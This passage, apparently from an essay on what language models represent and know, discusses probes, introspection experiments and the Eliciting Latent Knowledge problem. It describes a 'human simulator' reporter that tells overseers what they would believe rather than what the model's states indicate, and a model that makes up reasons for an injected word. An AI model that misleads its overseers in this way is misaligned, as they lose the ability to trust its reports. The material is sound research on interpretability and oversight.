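Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer of the trained network, but about 26% of the time on an untrained one. So training had put the information about the board into a form that was much easier to read.

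Next, they picked a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed, for instance from white to black. They did the same at each later layer and then recorded the network's predicted moves. In 1,000 test positions, these predictions differed from the legal moves on the *edited* board by an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked just as well for positions that no legal game can reach. Information about the board therefore passes a use test, since changing it changes the network's moves as a different board would.

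The linear probes had failed because they were trained to distinguish black discs from white ones. A black disc belongs to the player about to move on one turn and to the opponent on the next, so no single direction represented "black". *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that linear probes can read the same network if they are trained to distinguish the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the tests to several other language models.

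A failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that deleting one direction doesn't test whether a model needs the information, because a newly trained probe may still find it elsewhere in the activations. The same problem arose with the bird that remembered two caches of food.

### Standards for representation and belief

In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. The Othello network meets all three, since editing its activations makes it choose moves that fit a different board from the one in the actual game.

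*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts something close to the first two criteria but rejects misrepresentation as a criterion. Harding wanted representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure. It argues that neither explains anything by itself. This seems right, since the simulated agent that moved away from its food failed even though its record was perfectly accurate. But there is still a reason to keep the criterion, because the possibility of error is part of what distinguishes a representation from a dent in a car.

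It isn't obvious how activations could be false, since they always carry whatever information they carry. *Use and usability* (2026) suggests that error becomes possible once we assume a format that the rest of the system can use. If later layers can read activations only linearly, for example, even the best linear reader will make some mistakes, and we may count these as misrepresentations.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set four standards for something more like belief:

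- *Accuracy*: the representation should usually be right about things the model has had a chance to learn.
- *Coherence*: it should respect logic, so that if b(p) is the model's confidence in p, then b(not p) = 1 − b(p).
- *Uniformity*: the same representation should work for different subjects.
- *Use*: the model should rely on it when producing its output.

We can apply these criteria to a result from "The Geometry of Truth" (2023). Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark ran simple statements, such as ones about which country a city is in, through several language models and found a direction in the activations that accurately separated the true statements from the false ones. Probes trained on one subject often worked on another, which supports uniformity. When Marks and Tegmark shifted a model's activations along this direction, the model treated false statements as true and true ones as false,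 which supports use.

Coherence is the hardest standard to meet. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann tested earlier truth probes on negated statements and found that they generalised badly. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "Paris is in France" and 0.8 to "Paris is not in France". These add up to 1.7 instead of 1, and the probe may be responding only to how often people mention Paris and France together. Marks and Tegmark found that training probes on statements along with their negations helped. A probe trained this way gives better evidence of a belief-like state, but some of its coherence comes from the choice of training examples.

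### Facts that a model can't state

A truth direction doesn't show that a model knows any particular fact. Someone may recognise that Sydney isn't the capital of Australia without knowing that Canberra is. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore tested whether a model could rank many answers to the same question. Their measure is

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer).

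*External* scores use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, such as the probability of generating the answer, or of generating "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The *internal* score comes from a linear probe that reads the model's activations for a question and a proposed answer. If the internal score has a higher K than any external one, the model has what Gekhman and colleagues call hidden knowledge.

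One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. There is also a BMW engine called the B58. The model Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
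| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question, three fairly small models generated 1,000 answers, another model graded them, and the researchers added the correct answer if it was missing. In all three models, the probe beat every external score, by an average of 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These are relative figures, so if the best external score put half the pairs in the right order, a 40% gap would mean the probe ordered 70% correctly. On 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't generated a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

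The probe probably didn't supply the facts itself, because it was linear and was trained on other questions. It also doesn't seem to have simply favoured answers the model was likely to give, since that would have lowered its scores for answers the model never gave. But the comparison somewhat favours the probe, which learned from labelled answers while the external scores were untrained. The definition also requires the probe to beat every possible external score, and Gekhman and colleagues tried only three. A trained combination of the three might have narrowed the gap.

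Whether the model knows who makes the bus depends on which ability counts as knowing. A person who can't remember a name but recognises it at once is usually said to know it. The models have some of this ability, since asking them whether an answer was true worked better than looking at which answers they tended to generate. But when asked, Gemma couldn't distinguish "Volvo Buses" from "BMW Group". Only the probe could, and it isn't part of Gemma. Halpern and colleagues required a processor's algorithm to be part of its own state, so by their standard the model has no algorithmic knowledge of this fact unless it contains another way to get at it. In Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's terms, the information is in the system but not for it. Even "knowledge in the system" could be too generous, since the information may not guide anything the model does.

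The model and probe together do better than the model alone. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers raised the proportion of correct answers from 21.2% to 23.7%. The proportion would have been 32% if the correct answer had always been among the choices.

### A model asked about its own states

A language model can also answer questions about itself, but its answers may only imitate what people write about their own minds. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested for this by changing a model's internal state and asking whether it noticed. To get a pattern for "bread", he recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then added this pattern to the activations while the model answered a question about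 whether it detected an injected thought.

Claude Opus 4.1, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time, with the best layer and strength. Without an injection, none of the released models claimed to detect one in 100 trials. Zero in 100 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. By the formula that Fleming and Dolan used for bets, the sensitivity is then at least

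z(0.20) − z(0.03) ≈ −0.84 + 1.88 = 1.04.

The model's reports were related to its states, though it usually missed the injection. The injected patterns did not make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to answer yes does not explain the reports.

Lindsey required a model's report of its own state to be accurate and to be caused by that state. The model also mustn't work out the answer by reading what it has already written, and it must register the state internally before reporting it. A model with an impulse to say "love" could complete the sentence "I am thinking about" with that word without having registered the impulse. Lindsey had only indirect evidence that the model met this last requirement.

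In another experiment, he inserted an odd word such as "bread" into the model's response and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. If he had also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the word, the model often answered that the word was intentional, and sometimes made up a reason for it. The model apparently used its earlier activations to answer, as a monitor should. The made-up reasons resemble those of the shoppers who explained their choice between identical stockings.

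In a later study, Mahowald (2026) replicated the detection result in large open models but found that the models could often detect an injection without being able to say what it was. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". Such a mechanism resembles the two-rail checker, whose equal outputs show that something is wrong but not what. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, also reports moderate detection rates with no false alarms, and traces the ability mainly to the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a much smaller model that learned to report injections, including concepts that hadn't appeared in its training. So engineers can train a model to monitor some of its states, as Cleeremans and his colleagues trained a network to bet.

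### Which states a model can use freely

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the states that a model is in a position to talk about. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations h would affect the final layer, at the same token and later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h

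Multiplying a set of activations by J and applying the model's output step gives a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activations tend to make the model output, now or later. The researchers call this method the *Jacobian lens*. Unlike a probe, it needs no labels and cannot memorise them.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens gave a high score to "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, replacing the unstated intermediate step produced the answer that matched the replacement 70% of the time.

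An experiment with line widths bears more directly on knowledge. When Claude continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place. Number words didn't appear in the lens, and replacing the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties didn't change the line breaks. When someone asked how long a line was, numbers did appear in the lens, Claude answered "46", and the same replacement changed its answer to "65". The model used information about the width in both cases, but the information was in a form available to other processes only when the question required it. This illustrates Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's distinction, and the flexibility that GY seemed to lack.

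These patterns make up a small part of the activations. The researchers split their pattern for each concept into a part that the lens could describe and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it changed the model's report on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

Gurnee and colleagues compared this with *global workspace theory*, on which information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to many specialised processes in the brain. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, welcomed the result with colleagues in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). However, they noted that the model largely lacks the recurrent activity that sustains the brain's workspace, and that sudden, all-or-nothing entry into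 the model's workspace had yet to be fully demonstrated. They also distinguished making information available from self-monitoring, and saw only preliminary signs of self-monitoring in the model. A model can answer a question about line width without representing itself as knowing the width, so this kind of availability doesn't require a monitor.

Others have found similar patterns in different models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced some of the results on an open model, and *JLence* is an informal reproduction on small Qwen and Gemma models. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports the same signature in two models that pass activations through the same layers repeatedly.

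The comparison with the brain is more controversial. According to the newsletter *Anthropic’s global workvibes theory*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel called it unfalsifiable and trivial, because it keeps few of global workspace theory's requirements beyond those that naturally go with being reportable. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the method finds something significant whether or not it resembles a global workspace. Hoel is right that the lens selects reportable states by design. But the finding about reasoning isn't trivial, because that design didn't guarantee that replacing "spider" would change a calculation in which the model never mentions spiders.

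### The reporter problem

Honest answers to questions would be a more useful guide than single words to what a model has information about. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu considered training a second network, the *reporter*, to answer questions by reading the first network's activations. They imagined a vault that protects a diamond. The first network, the *predictor*, predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor's activations may carry the information that the diamond is gone, even though the predicted video looks normal.

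People would train the reporter on cases where they think they know the answer. Two different kinds of reporter could do well on these cases. The *direct translator* answers according to what the predictor's activations indicate about the diamond. The *human simulator* uses the activations to work out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that answer.

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator | Person's label |
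|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theft in plain view | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| Theft hidden by a picture | Diamond | No | Yes | Yes |

If hidden thefts never occur in training, both reporters get every answer right. If they do occur, people mislabel them. With 5 hidden thefts in 1,000 examples, the human simulator would match all 1,000 labels and the direct translator only 995, so training would favour the wrong one. Christiano and his colleagues considered several remedies, such as favouring simpler or faster reporters, and described a possible counterexample to each. For instance, if the predictor represents the world very differently from how people do, translating its states may be more complicated than simulating a person.

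Truth probes face the same problem on a smaller scale. Gekhman and colleagues took their correct answers from a database that people compiled. People's beliefs about who manufactures a bus are nearly always true, so the results don't show whether the probe followed the truth or people's beliefs. A label-free method that Collin Burns and colleagues published in 2022 looks for a direction that assigns a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. But a particular person's beliefs can satisfy this condition too. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues added the opinion of a character called Alice to each text, and the method sometimes found Alice's opinion instead of the right answer.

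No training method is yet known to rule out the human simulator. In May 2026, Anthropic released models that translate the activations of several open models into ordinary text (discussed in the forum thread *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). Fluent text is easier to use than a probe's score, but it could come from either kind of reporter. Editing activations helps show what information a model uses, as it did with the Othello board. But a predictor might use information about both people's beliefs and the diamond, so this test wouldn't show which of the two a reporter was reading.

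The reporter problem resembles the monitoring regress, because another network has to read the first network's states. But a direct translator doesn't need a monitor of its own, because it needn't know anything as long as its answers depend on the right states in the right way. The difficulty is getting training to produce one. Fodor raised a very similar difficulty for Dretske's account of learning, arguing that a child's lessons couldn't settle whether her state meant "bird" or "bird or aeroplane". Here, the training labels can't settle whether "yes" means that the diamond is there or that a person would think so.

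Training a second reporter to check the first wouldn't help if people labelled its examples from the same video. A scale under the diamond would help, because it would expose a thief who left only a picture. A cleverer thief could leave a stone of the same weight, so people might need another check. Each useful check adds information about the vault, whereas each new monitor in the regress only added another reader of the same circuit.
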